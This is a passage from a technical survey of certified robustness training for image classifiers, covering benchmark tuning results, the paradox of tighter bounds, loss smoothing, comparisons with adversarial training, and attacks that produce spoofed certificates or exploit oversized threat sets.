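5. Run the complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, on the networks on the merged front, leaving out near-duplicates.

This gives 300 trained networks for each method and benchmark, close to the 250 that the search in CTBENCH needed in some cases. That search excluded networks with extreme trade-offs, for example by requiring at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy at 2/255. For MTL-IBP, the search took 237 hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,577 hours for TinyImageNet.

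The weak point of this procedure is that it ranks networks by low-compute verification. Across all methods and benchmarks, these rankings of the networks on the front had an average correlation of 0.76 with the rankings from complete verification, where 1 means identical rankings. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33. Proofs for these networks depend heavily on branch and bound, so the search may have missed some MTL-IBP networks that the complete verifier would have rated highly.

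### What the tuned methods achieve

The table compares the scores in CTBENCH with those of networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts. Each pair of numbers gives clean and certified accuracy.

| Method | | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBENCH | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| | front | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
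| CROWN-IBP | CTBENCH | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| | front | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | CTBENCH | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| | front | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | CTBENCH | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| | front | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

CROWN-IBP at 2/255 and SABR on TinyImageNet changed the most. CROWN-IBP gained 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy, which leaves it only 3.5 and 3.6 points behind MTL-IBP. SABR's accuracy loss on TinyImageNet, relative to the ordinary network in CTBENCH, fell from 17.4 points to 5.9. Much of the accuracy loss measured earlier for these two methods therefore came from poor settings. The reduction may be somewhat overstated, because nobody searched 300 settings for the ordinary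 network, and such a search might have improved it too.

Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP work better with more weight on the clean loss and a gradual transition from the clean loss to the bounded loss, often a longer one than in earlier work. Gowal and colleagues' original schedule included this transition, but later researchers had largely dropped it. Training at a larger radius than the one used in the test also affected the trade-off in many cases.

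At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP have networks on the combined front of all four methods. SABR is generally better for high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 2/255, one network on SABR's front has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, both higher than in the original MTL-IBP result. Its accuracy loss is 9.3 points. CC-IBP performed about as well as MTL-IBP at this radius, and Exp-IBP slightly worse.

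At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, with IBP and CROWN-IBP ahead at the highest clean accuracies. Certified accuracy has hardly changed there in five years. Shi and colleagues' 2021 IBP network had 48.94% clean and 34.97% certified accuracy. With better settings, IBP reaches 52.59% and 35.09%, and SABR reaches 54.93% and 34.96%. Tuning IBP thus raised clean accuracy by about 3.7 points, and SABR's new loss added another 2.3. On MNIST at 0.3, the tuned methods are also almost equal, and Kaulen and colleagues suggest that training with interval bounds has reached its limit on that benchmark.

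A full search is not always necessary. Kaulen and colleagues also trained networks with MTL-IBP using the published settings and varying only α, the weight of the interval loss, over 20 values. At 8/255, this gave a front about as good as the full search did. At 2/255, the full search found better networks on some parts of the front. The comparison used verification that takes little compute, and it had already taken effort to find the published settings.

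### Tuning on test images

Mao et al. and Kaulen et al. tuned on the test images, as is common, so that their scores would be comparable with earlier work. Like the results of De Palma et al., these scores may be higher than the networks would achieve on new images.

To measure the effect of tuning on test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test images. At 2/255, every front from this search lay below the corresponding front from tuning on test images, and at 8/255 this was almost always true. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well the methods perform on new data. Part of the difference could come from the smaller training set, since networks trained on fewer images are usually less accurate.

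Random variation adds to the problem. A certified accuracy of 64% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point, and many claimed improvements are no larger than that. Training the same network again also gives a different result. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three random seeds and reported only the best result. Kaulen and colleagues trained each network once during the search, so a lucky run could put a setting on the front. When they retrained the settings on their fronts with three seeds, some turned out to be dominated by others. The standard deviation was at most half a point, and they treat smaller differences as ties.

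These problems affect the ranking of methods more than the measured drop in accuracy. An error of one or two points can reverse the order of SABR and MTL-IBP, but it is small compared with the 37-point drop at 8/255. If the defended networks were tuned on test images and the ordinary one was not, the true drop is slightly larger than the measured one.

### Scores of the distillation methods

AD-CERT and CC-Dist, the two methods from 2026 that learn from an adversarially trained teacher, have some of the highest reported scores. The table gives clean and certified accuracy. The figures for CC-Dist and for CC-IBP, which uses the same loss without a teacher, are averages over six training runs.

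| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

Compared with the ordinary networks in CTBENCH, CC-Dist loses 9.7 points of accuracy at 2/255, 36.1 points at 8/255 and 4.1 points on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT loses 12.1, 37.6 and 7.9 points, respectively.

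The evidence that a teacher helps is strongest for CC-Dist, because De Palma trained the networks with and without the teacher in the same way. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, clean and certified accuracy both improved by more than the variation between runs can explain. At 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a radius of 1/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 26.41% to 28.62% and certified accuracy from 13.56% to 14.12%. The teacher's own clean accuracy was 40.30%, so on this harder dataset certified training lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points even compared with adversarial training.

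Melis and colleagues took most of the scores for rival methods from CTBENCH. They started with its settings for MTL-IBP and adjusted a few by hand, so they did much less tuning than Kaulen and colleagues. But they chose the weight of the interval loss partly by looking at certified accuracy, and the teacher for 8/255 by comparing the students' results, so their scores may also be higher than they would be on new data. They used a different verifier from CTBENCH's. At 8/255, they trained AD-CERT and MTL-IBP with three seeds each and obtained average certified accuracies of 35.78% and 35.05%. The standard deviation for MTL-IBP was 0.90 points, so AD-CERT's 0.73-point lead is uncertain.

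Distillation has only a small advantage over the better-tuned older methods. At 2/255, CC-Dist and the SABR network with 81.96% clean accuracy are within half a point of each other on both clean and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, SABR's front includes a network with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, which is better than AD-CERT on both, though CC-Dist has the highest clean accuracy on that dataset. A search over 300 settings might improve the distillation methods too, but nobody has yet published a comparison in which all these methods received the same search.

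AD-CERT's 65.08%, the highest certified accuracy here at 2/255, is 2.4 points below the 67.49% limit that Zhang and Sun calculated from uncertain labels. Given the doubts about that calculation, the small gap is weak evidence that progress must soon end.

### A different architecture at the large radius

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has stalled only for ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. SortNet, a Lipschitz network from 2022, reaches 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this radius, according to the comparison by Melis and colleagues. This is about a point higher than AD-CERT in clean accuracy and 4.6 points higher in certified accuracy.

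Each neuron in SortNet takes the absolute differences between its inputs and a set of learned values, sorts them by size, and computes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The output of each neuron, and of the whole network, therefore never changes by more than the largest change in any input. If every pixel changes by at most ε, no score changes by more than ε and no margin falls by more than 2ε, so an image is certified at 8/255 if its smallest margin is above 16/255 (about 0.063).

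SortNet does badly at small radii. At 2/255, it has 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy, which is close to CTBENCH's IBP network and far behind SABR. On TinyImageNet, it has 25.69% and 18.18%. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at large radii. SortNet's result at least shows that more than about 36% of CIFAR-10 images can be certified at 8/255. Its clean accuracy at that radius is still 36.4 points below the ordinary CNN7's, though part of the gap may come from the change of architecture.

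### Different distances and radii

A certified accuracy is meaningful only for a given dataset, radius and measure of distance. MTL-IBP certifies 93.90% of MNIST images at 0.3 and 35.41% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, although the MNIST radius is almost ten times as large. Most pixels in MNIST images are nearly black or nearly white, so dark and light pixels remain easy to tell apart after a change of 0.3, but the same change could erase most of the detail in a photograph.

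For the same dataset and distance measure, a certificate at radius 8/255 implies one at 2/255, but not vice versa, because the larger radius allows every change the smaller one does and more. The MTL-IBP network trained for 8/255 therefore has at least 35.41% certified accuracy at 2/255.

Certified accuracies may not be comparable when they use different distance measures. Most Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing certify a Euclidean ball, while the methods in CTBENCH certify a box in which every pixel value moves independently. On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 0.5 allows an attacker to change one value by 0.5, or 127 brightness steps, if the others stay the same. The box at 8/255 doesn't allow that change, but it does allow all 3,072 values to change by 8 steps each, which is a Euclidean distance of 1.74 and far outside the ball. If one network has 60% certified accuracy in the ball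 and another has 35% in the box, neither result implies the other.

One can convert a result by finding a ball that contains the box, or a box that contains the ball, but the conversion is wasteful. Even the 2/255 box on CIFAR-10 needs a ball of radius 0.43. Conversely, Mao and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 1 fits only in a box where every pixel can take any brightness. Interval bounds for that box would be meaningless. The conversion also depends on image size. TinyImageNet images have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so a 1/255 box on TinyImageNet needs the same Euclidean radius as a 2/255 box on CIFAR-10.

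Mao and colleagues compared their results with Adaptive Randomised Smoothing, a recent form of randomised smoothing, at the pixel radii of their benchmark. MTL-IBP had higher clean and certified accuracy at both 2/255 and 8/255. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, Adaptive Randomised Smoothing had 65.47% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 51.98% of images at 2/255, but only 8.96% at 8/255. Its best certified accuracy at 8/255 was 14.57%, with noise of standard deviation 1.5 and a clean accuracy of 39.86%.

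The formula for ordinary smoothing helps explain the steep fall. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the runner-up gets every vote that the top class does not. A Euclidean radius of 0.43 then requires the top class to win about 81% of the noisy copies, and a radius of 1.74 requires about 99.97%. More noise lowers the required share but makes the images harder to recognise. This comparison favours interval training because it uses the distance that interval training was designed for. It does not imply that smoothing is worse at Euclidean radii, where De Palma describes both smoothing and Lipschitz networks as very effective.

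Neither kind of certificate covers ordinary changes such as fog or a different brightness. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured accuracy on the corrupted images as a fraction of clean accuracy. On MNIST, where all the networks have similar clean accuracy and the fraction is therefore a fair comparison, certified training improved it for most corruptions but reduced it for changes in brightness, which shift many pixels together by more than the radius. On CIFAR-10, certified networks can have much lower clean accuracy, so one can keep a larger fraction of it and still classify fewer corrupted images correctly than the ordinary network.

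## Controlled experiments on what causes the cost

Benchmarks compare complete training methods, which differ in several ways at once, so they rarely show why accuracy falls. Changing one factor at a time can separate the effect of a bound's tightness from the effects of network size, the radius and the use of attacks.

### Tighter bounds, worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five bounds: IBP, CROWN, CROWN-IBP, Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation, and hBox. hBox tracks how neurons depend on each other through linear layers and stable ReLUs, but replaces the output of every unstable ReLU with an interval.

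To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained network and counted how many test images each bound could certify at each of 100 radii. The tightness score is the area under the resulting curve, and a higher score means a tighter bound. They then trained a network with each bound and certified it with the same bound. The table gives clean and certified accuracy at two radii.

| Bound | Tightness | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 | Loss has jumps | High sensitivity |
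|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 97.2 / 94.6 | 95.9 / 86.8 | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1 / 92.7 | 95.1 / 83.7 | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 98.5 / 93.4 | 93.4 / 75.4 | yes | yes |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 97.0 / 94.9 | 92.5 / 69.8 | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 96.8 / 94.5 | 92.6 / 70.2 | yes | yes |

At the larger radius, IBP, the loosest bound, gave the highest clean and certified accuracy. Ordinary training reached 98.7% clean accuracy. Training with IBP lowered this by 2.8 points, and training with either of the two tightest bounds lowered it by about 6. This advantage for a looser bound is the paradox of certified training. It largely disappeared at the smaller radius, and on a five-layer fully connected network the tighter bound did better. Wong and Kolter's relaxation gave that network 98.3% clean and 92.5% certified accuracy, compared with 94.8% and 89.5% for IBP.

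If one bound is at least as tight as another on every network, it certifies every image that the looser bound certifies, so the best certified accuracy that any choice of weights can achieve is at least as high. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, yet training with hBox gave a worse network. The gap is larger than chance would explain, since ten IBP runs averaged 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. Training with hBox must therefore have failed to find good weights that exist.

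### Jumps and sensitivity

Gradient descent relies on the slope of the loss at the current weights, which gives no warning of a sudden jump. Jovanović and colleagues found such jumps in three of the five bounds. Take a network with one weight, w, whose output is

ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1.

For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1. The value entering the ReLU ranges from w − 1 to w + 1, so CROWN uses the lower line 0 if w is zero or negative, which gives a lower bound of 1, and the line z if w is positive, which gives a lower bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as soon as w rises above zero, although the true minimum is still 1.

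Sensitivity, the other property they examined, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. They shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient. With IBP and hBox, the bound is then piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and Wong and Kolter's relaxation use an upper line with slope u/(u − ℓ), where both u and ℓ depend on δ. Combining many such ratios over several layers gives a fraction of polynomials, and its degree is the sensitivity. For the five-layer network, with up to 400 neurons per layer, the formula gives a worst-case limit above a trillion. A function of high degree may still be nearly flat, but it can also have many poor local minima.

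Jovanović and colleagues checked the loss for jumps every 50 steps while training the five-layer network. They evaluated it at 500 points along a short line in the gradient direction, and counted a jump wherever the change between two adjacent points was more than about ten times the change on either side. hBox had jumps mainly at the start, when many neurons were switching between stable and unstable, and CROWN had more later. They calculated sensitivity by putting the number of layers with unstable neurons into their formula, rather than measuring it from the shape of the loss.

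Every tight bound in the table has at least one of the two defects, so the table alone cannot show that the defects harmed training. In a further experiment, Jovanović and colleagues varied the jumps separately. They loosened IBP by widening each interval that enters a ReLU, either by a constant ω on each side or by an amount that moves between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern. The sawtooth version is always tighter. At ω = 2, certified accuracy was 73.4% with constant widening and 78.3% with a sawtooth that had one jump per unit. It fell to 68.0% with 100 jumps per unit and to 11.3% with 1,000, which means the network had learned nothing. All the sawtooth versions are about equally tight, so this is good evidence that frequent jumps can ruin training. At ω = 0.01, where the jumps are tiny, their number made almost no difference.

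Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar explanation by measuring smoothness. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and measured how much the loss varied along each gradient step and how much the gradient changed between consecutive steps. Early in training, when ε was small, the loss was 0.85 with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP and 1.64 with IBP. The two tighter methods also had less stable gradients. By the end IBP had overtaken them, and its test error at the full radius was 73.2%, compared with 73.9% for Wong and Kolter's relaxation and 75.8% for CROWN-IBP.

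Lee and colleagues proved a limit on how much the loss gradient can change in one step, which is larger when the slopes of the relaxation's linear bounds change quickly with the weights. IBP's bounds are constants, so their slopes are always zero. Jovanović and colleagues object that the proof assumes a continuous bound, which excludes CROWN-IBP. But Lee and colleagues also tested the idea with a variant of CROWN-IBP that has more zero slopes. It began with the same loss as CROWN-IBP and ended with a test error of 70.9%, the lowest of the four.

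### Smoothing the loss

If a rough loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tight bounds show their advantage. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of loss(θ + noise),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average has no jumps, provided that the loss does not grow too fast. In the one-weight example, with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound declines gradually from 0.98 at w = −0.2 to 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.22 at w = 0.2. If σ is too small, the bad minima remain, and if it is too large, the smoothed loss is almost flat.

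The average takes too much computation to calculate exactly. One approximation, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of weights, θ + noise and θ − noise, and estimates the gradient from the differences. It doesn't need the gradient of the bound, so a jump in the bound does not distort the estimate. But Balauca and colleagues used 256 altered copies of the network per step, and some runs took over a week on eight GPUs, so they applied PGPE only to networks with a few thousand weights. They used the same branch-and-bound verifier for every network. The table gives clean and certified accuracy.

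| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.02 / 91.23 | 95.95 / 90.04 | 94.52 / 87.02 | 97.44 / 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.02 / 77.23 | 85.70 / 66.69 | 89.16 / 74.00 | 91.05 / 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.05 / 37.69 | 47.70 / 36.72 | 44.55 / 34.09 | 54.17 / 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.63 / 25.72 | 33.06 / 22.97 | 30.48 / 21.75 | 31.37 / 22.19 |

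IBP has higher clean and certified accuracy than CROWN in all four settings when trained with ordinary gradients, and lower in all four when trained with PGPE. The explanation predicts this reversal, but PGPE also made IBP worse. At 8/255, CROWN also did worse with PGPE than without it, and overtook IBP only because IBP's accuracy fell further.

The starting weights also differed, since PGPE training began from an adversarially trained network and the other runs began from random weights. In a separate MNIST test, the starting network already had 94.02% certified accuracy, and PGPE with 256 copies raised it only to 94.19%. Comparing IBP with CROWN under PGPE is fairer than comparing PGPE with ordinary gradients, because the IBP and CROWN runs under PGPE both began from adversarially trained networks.

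For larger networks, Balauca and colleagues used RGS, which averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly altered copies of the weights and was up to 40 times faster than PGPE. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, RGS raised CROWN's clean accuracy from 65.43% to 67.88% and its certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. The training settings were otherwise the same, so this is the best-controlled test of smoothing. MTL-IBP, with settings tuned for this network, reached 67.03% clean and 53.81% certified accuracy.

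The RGS results are limited evidence about the paradox for two reasons. First, averaging gradients does not remove jumps, because the slopes on either side of a jump do not reflect it, so the gain must have another cause. Second, CROWN without smoothing was already far ahead of IBP, which reached only 54.92% clean and 45.36% certified accuracy on this network, so the paradox did not occur at this radius.

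Smoothing alone did not bring CROWN up to IBP's accuracy at the large radius, where the paradox is strongest. At 8/255, CROWN with RGS had 40.10% clean and 25.25% certified accuracy on the five-layer network, against 41.05% and 29.12% for IBP. Starting from IBP-trained weights raised CROWN's results to 41.66% and 29.25%, still below MTL-IBP's. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need IBP's strong restrictions on the network, because many more neurons are unstable there and proofs become much harder. They also acknowledge that roughness may not be the only cause of the paradox.

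### Weights, boxes and network size

Interval training can lower the bounded loss by shrinking weights or switching neurons off, even when those weights and neurons help classify the image. Both changes also make the activations smaller and less varied.

But shrinking weights uniformly is not enough. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tested a penalty called ForwAbs, which passes the interval widths through a copy of the network with the ReLUs removed and each weight replaced by its absolute value, then adds the total output width to the loss. ForwAbs lowered the IBP loss to about the level that MTL-IBP reached, but a strong penalty on the sum of all absolute weights did not lower it that far. The bound depends on products of weights along paths through the network, and some of these products can be large even when the sum of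 absolute weights is small.

Mao and colleagues, whose theorems explain when interval bounds are exact, also measured propagation tightness in trained ReLU networks. Tightness depended mainly on the size of the box used in training rather than on the perturbation radius. Methods that propagate small boxes increased tightness less than full interval training did, and performed better. Training without interval bounds barely increased tightness, and gave higher clean accuracy but less robustness.

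In the five-layer CIFAR-10 network that Balauca and colleagues trained at 2/255, replacing full interval bounds with SABR, which uses a smaller box, raised clean accuracy from 54.92% to 66.73% and certified accuracy from 45.36% to 52.11%. SABR received more tuning, so the smaller box may not account for the whole gain.

Mao and colleagues found that making networks wider improved the certified accuracy of the leading methods, while making them deeper did not. Balauca and colleagues also found that width helped. Widening the five-layer network from 281,000 to 1.25 million weights raised MTL-IBP from 67.03% to 70.60% clean accuracy and from 53.81% to 56.36% certified accuracy. CROWN with RGS gained more, reaching 72.64% clean and 59.34% certified accuracy. The gap in clean accuracy between these networks and ordinarily trained ones may not have narrowed, however, because an ordinary network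 would probably improve with width too.

The effect of depth is harder to isolate. Interval widths can grow with every layer, so a tighter bound should help more in a deeper network. At 2/255, CROWN with RGS beat IBP by 6.9 points of clean accuracy on a three-layer network and by 13.0 points on the five-layer one, but the five-layer network also had about 40 times as many weights. De Palma and colleagues found that the initial IBP loss of an 18-layer network was too large for pure interval training on a short schedule.

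### Certified against adversarial training

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, asked whether certified training at least makes a network harder to attack. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet against two threat sets, the box of independent pixel changes and the Euclidean ball. The certified methods were IBP, Shi and colleagues' faster version of IBP, CROWN-IBP, and Wong and Kolter's relaxation. They tested all the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, so a weak verifier could not put certified training at a disadvantage. The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy for the box, rounded for CIFAR-10.

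| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter | Fast IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.2 / 97.9 | 99.0 / 97.4 | 99.1 / 98.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2 / 90.5 | 89.0 / 77.6 | 98.5 / 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83 / 62 | 67 / 57 | 64 / 52 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 76 / 30 | 27 / 23 | 46 / 33 |

At a radius of 2/255, certified training had lower clean and adversarial accuracy than adversarial training. Fast IBP had higher adversarial accuracy than adversarial training on MNIST at every radius tested, and slightly higher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was lower in every case. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training beat the best certified method by up to 35 points in clean accuracy and 20 points in adversarial accuracy.

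The gap was wider for the Euclidean ball. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 36/255, adversarial accuracy was 70% for adversarial training, 55% for Wong and Kolter's relaxation and 15% for fast IBP. The tightest bound was the best of the certified methods, as it was for the box at 2/255. Together with the results of Jovanović and Balauca, this suggests that the paradox is specific to large pixel-wise changes.

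To find out what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used artificial data in which two classes lie on spheres of different radii around the same centre. They compared adversarial training with Wong and Kolter's relaxation and varied three things:

- The attacker's directions. The attacker could move an input only along k random perpendicular directions. A larger k makes it likelier that one of them points towards the other class. The gap grew to as much as 25 points of clean accuracy and 45 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gaps were 15 and 5 points.
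- The radius. The gap grew steadily with it, on the spheres and on CIFAR-10.
- The distance between the classes. Moving the spheres closer together widened the gap to as much as 30 points of clean accuracy and 35 points of robust accuracy.

All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons during training, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose this increase as the common cause. They note that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence is only correlational. The test that added directions has another weakness, because adding directions also gives the attacker more options.

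The main comparison tested complete methods, mostly with settings from their original papers. It did not include losses that mix attacks with bounds, and later results with such losses weaken part of its conclusion. In CTBENCH at 2/255, MTL-IBP was 9.9 points behind adversarial training in clean accuracy and 4.7 points behind in adversarial accuracy. De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured a much larger clean gap for Wong and Kolter's relaxation, roughly 17 points, but about the same adversarial gap. At 8/255, both studies still show a large loss of clean accuracy, but neither finds that networks trained with the best certified methods are easier to attack than those trained with standard adversarial training.

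### Using bounds to improve adversarial training

De Palma and colleagues tuned certified losses for adversarial accuracy instead of certified accuracy. They started from a known weakness of adversarial training with single-step attacks, which change every pixel by the full ε in the direction the gradient indicates. These attacks need far less computation than attacks with five or ten steps, but a network trained on them can suddenly become useless against stronger attacks while still resisting the single-step one. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

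A single step finds a near-worst input only if the loss is almost linear across the threat set, and in networks with the failure it is far from linear there. Penalizing interval widths probably helps by limiting how much the neurons can vary, which should make the single step more accurate.

On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, adversarial accuracy under single-step training fell to nearly zero about halfway through training at a perturbation radius of 8/255, and by the third pass through the data at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs with a large enough weight prevented the collapse at both radii. The attack stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the bound term caused the improvement.

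De Palma and colleagues also trained the seven-layer CNN7 for 160 epochs. They used N-FGSM, a single-step attack with added noise, and tuned the weight of the bound for most settings. The table gives adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Single step with Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
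| Single step with ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
| IBP only | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |
| Five steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| Ten steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |

At 8/255, the bound terms added less than a point, and ten-step training was best. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, pure interval training beat every form of adversarial training in the table without using any attack. But it scored only 16.73%, and random guessing among ten classes scores 10%, so the result is of little practical use and mainly shows how badly adversarial training does at that radius.

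The advantage did not hold on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The bound terms still prevented the collapse, but multi-step attacks produced better networks. ELLE, a regulariser that directly encourages linearity, also beat the certified losses at every radius on CIFAR-100 with the 18-layer network. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, single-step training never collapsed, but MTL-IBP made the network more prone to collapse at 12/255.

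These results are compatible with those of De Bartolomeis and colleagues, who trained on the bounds at full strength and mostly at smaller radii. A bound term can help when the attack used in training is too weak for the radius. De Palma and colleagues chose their settings for accuracy under attack, so the gains in the table do not show that bounds reduce the drop in clean accuracy.

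## Attacks on models that carry a robustness certificate

A robustness certificate proves that a network gives the same prediction for every input in the threat set. It protects a user only if the attacker's altered input stays within that set, every input in the set has the same true class, and the deployed program computes the function that the proof describes. If any of these assumptions fails, an attacker can mislead a certified model even though the proof is correct.

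### Changes outside the threat set

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images by more than the certified radius in ways a person hardly notices. The changes are large when measured pixel by pixel, but they are smooth, affect the red, green and blue values about equally and barely shift the colour balance, so they resemble a soft shadow. They looked for altered images that the network misclassifies by a wide margin, so that the wrong prediction receives its own certificate, which they call a spoofed certificate.

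They tested CROWN-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 that Zhang and colleagues had released. The table gives average percentages.

| Radius | Networks | Unmodified images: correct and certified | Altered images: wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.45 | 46.11 |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.10 | 50.23 |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.85 | 33.06 |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.83 | 32.68 |

The networks certified wrong predictions on altered images slightly more often than correct predictions on unaltered ones. The rate at 2/255 is uncertain because the paper's text gives roughly 15%, which does not match its table.

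The attack also worked on randomised smoothing. One version succeeded on every validation image for which the smoothed classifier gave a prediction. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii on average than the unmodified ones at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. A defender who rejected images with a small radius would therefore have rejected mostly unmodified ones. On ImageNet, the average radii were about equal at the lowest noise level and smaller for altered images at the two higher levels. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, so a wider search might have found larger radii.

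Spoofed certificates are still valid, because a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays constant around the image the network receives. In the two-unit network from the earlier examples, the prediction at (1, 0) is provably correct for every change of up to 0.2. An attacker who lowers x₁ by 0.8 reaches (0.2, 0), where the margin is −1.1. No further change of up to 0.2 can raise the margin above −0.7, so the wrong prediction at this point has a valid certificate at ε = 0.2.

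These attacks do not affect certified accuracy on a benchmark, because the tester knows the true labels and considers only attackers who stay within ε of the test images. A deployed system has neither the true label nor the original image. As *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out, certificates cannot distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, because both kinds can be certified.

A certificate can help an attacker by showing that any successful change must be larger than the certified radius. An attack in *Et Tu Certifications* that uses this kind of information found the smallest damaging change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. A service that publishes a radius with each prediction may therefore make small damaging changes easier to find.

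### Threat sets that contain more than one class

A larger threat set covers more attacks, but it may also contain images of another class. If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, a network certified to classify every image in the 3's threat set as a 3 will misclassify the 5.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens on MNIST. For each of 100 random test images, a program searched within the radius for a version that looks like a different digit. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half unmodified and half altered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified images, and more than 90% agreed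 on the other two, so carelessness cannot explain the results.

| Alteration | Radius | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with 87% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at this radius, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labellers' choices only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, its predictions matched the labellers' choices 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

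An ordinary network matched people's labels more often than the robust ones did, because robust training had made those networks ignore changes that matter to people. Among the program's radius-0.4 images that people had relabelled, the ordinary network matched the new label 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network adversarially trained at radius 0.3. For radius-0.3 images, the figures were 33% and 0%.

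A radius of 0.3 is standard for MNIST, and the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH had 93.90% certified accuracy at that radius. If 21% of all test images have a permitted version that people would label differently, then on at least 15% of the test images this network has a certificate and is provably wrong about a permitted version. The estimate is rough because it rests on 100 images, but it shows that certified accuracy at this radius partly rewards mistakes.

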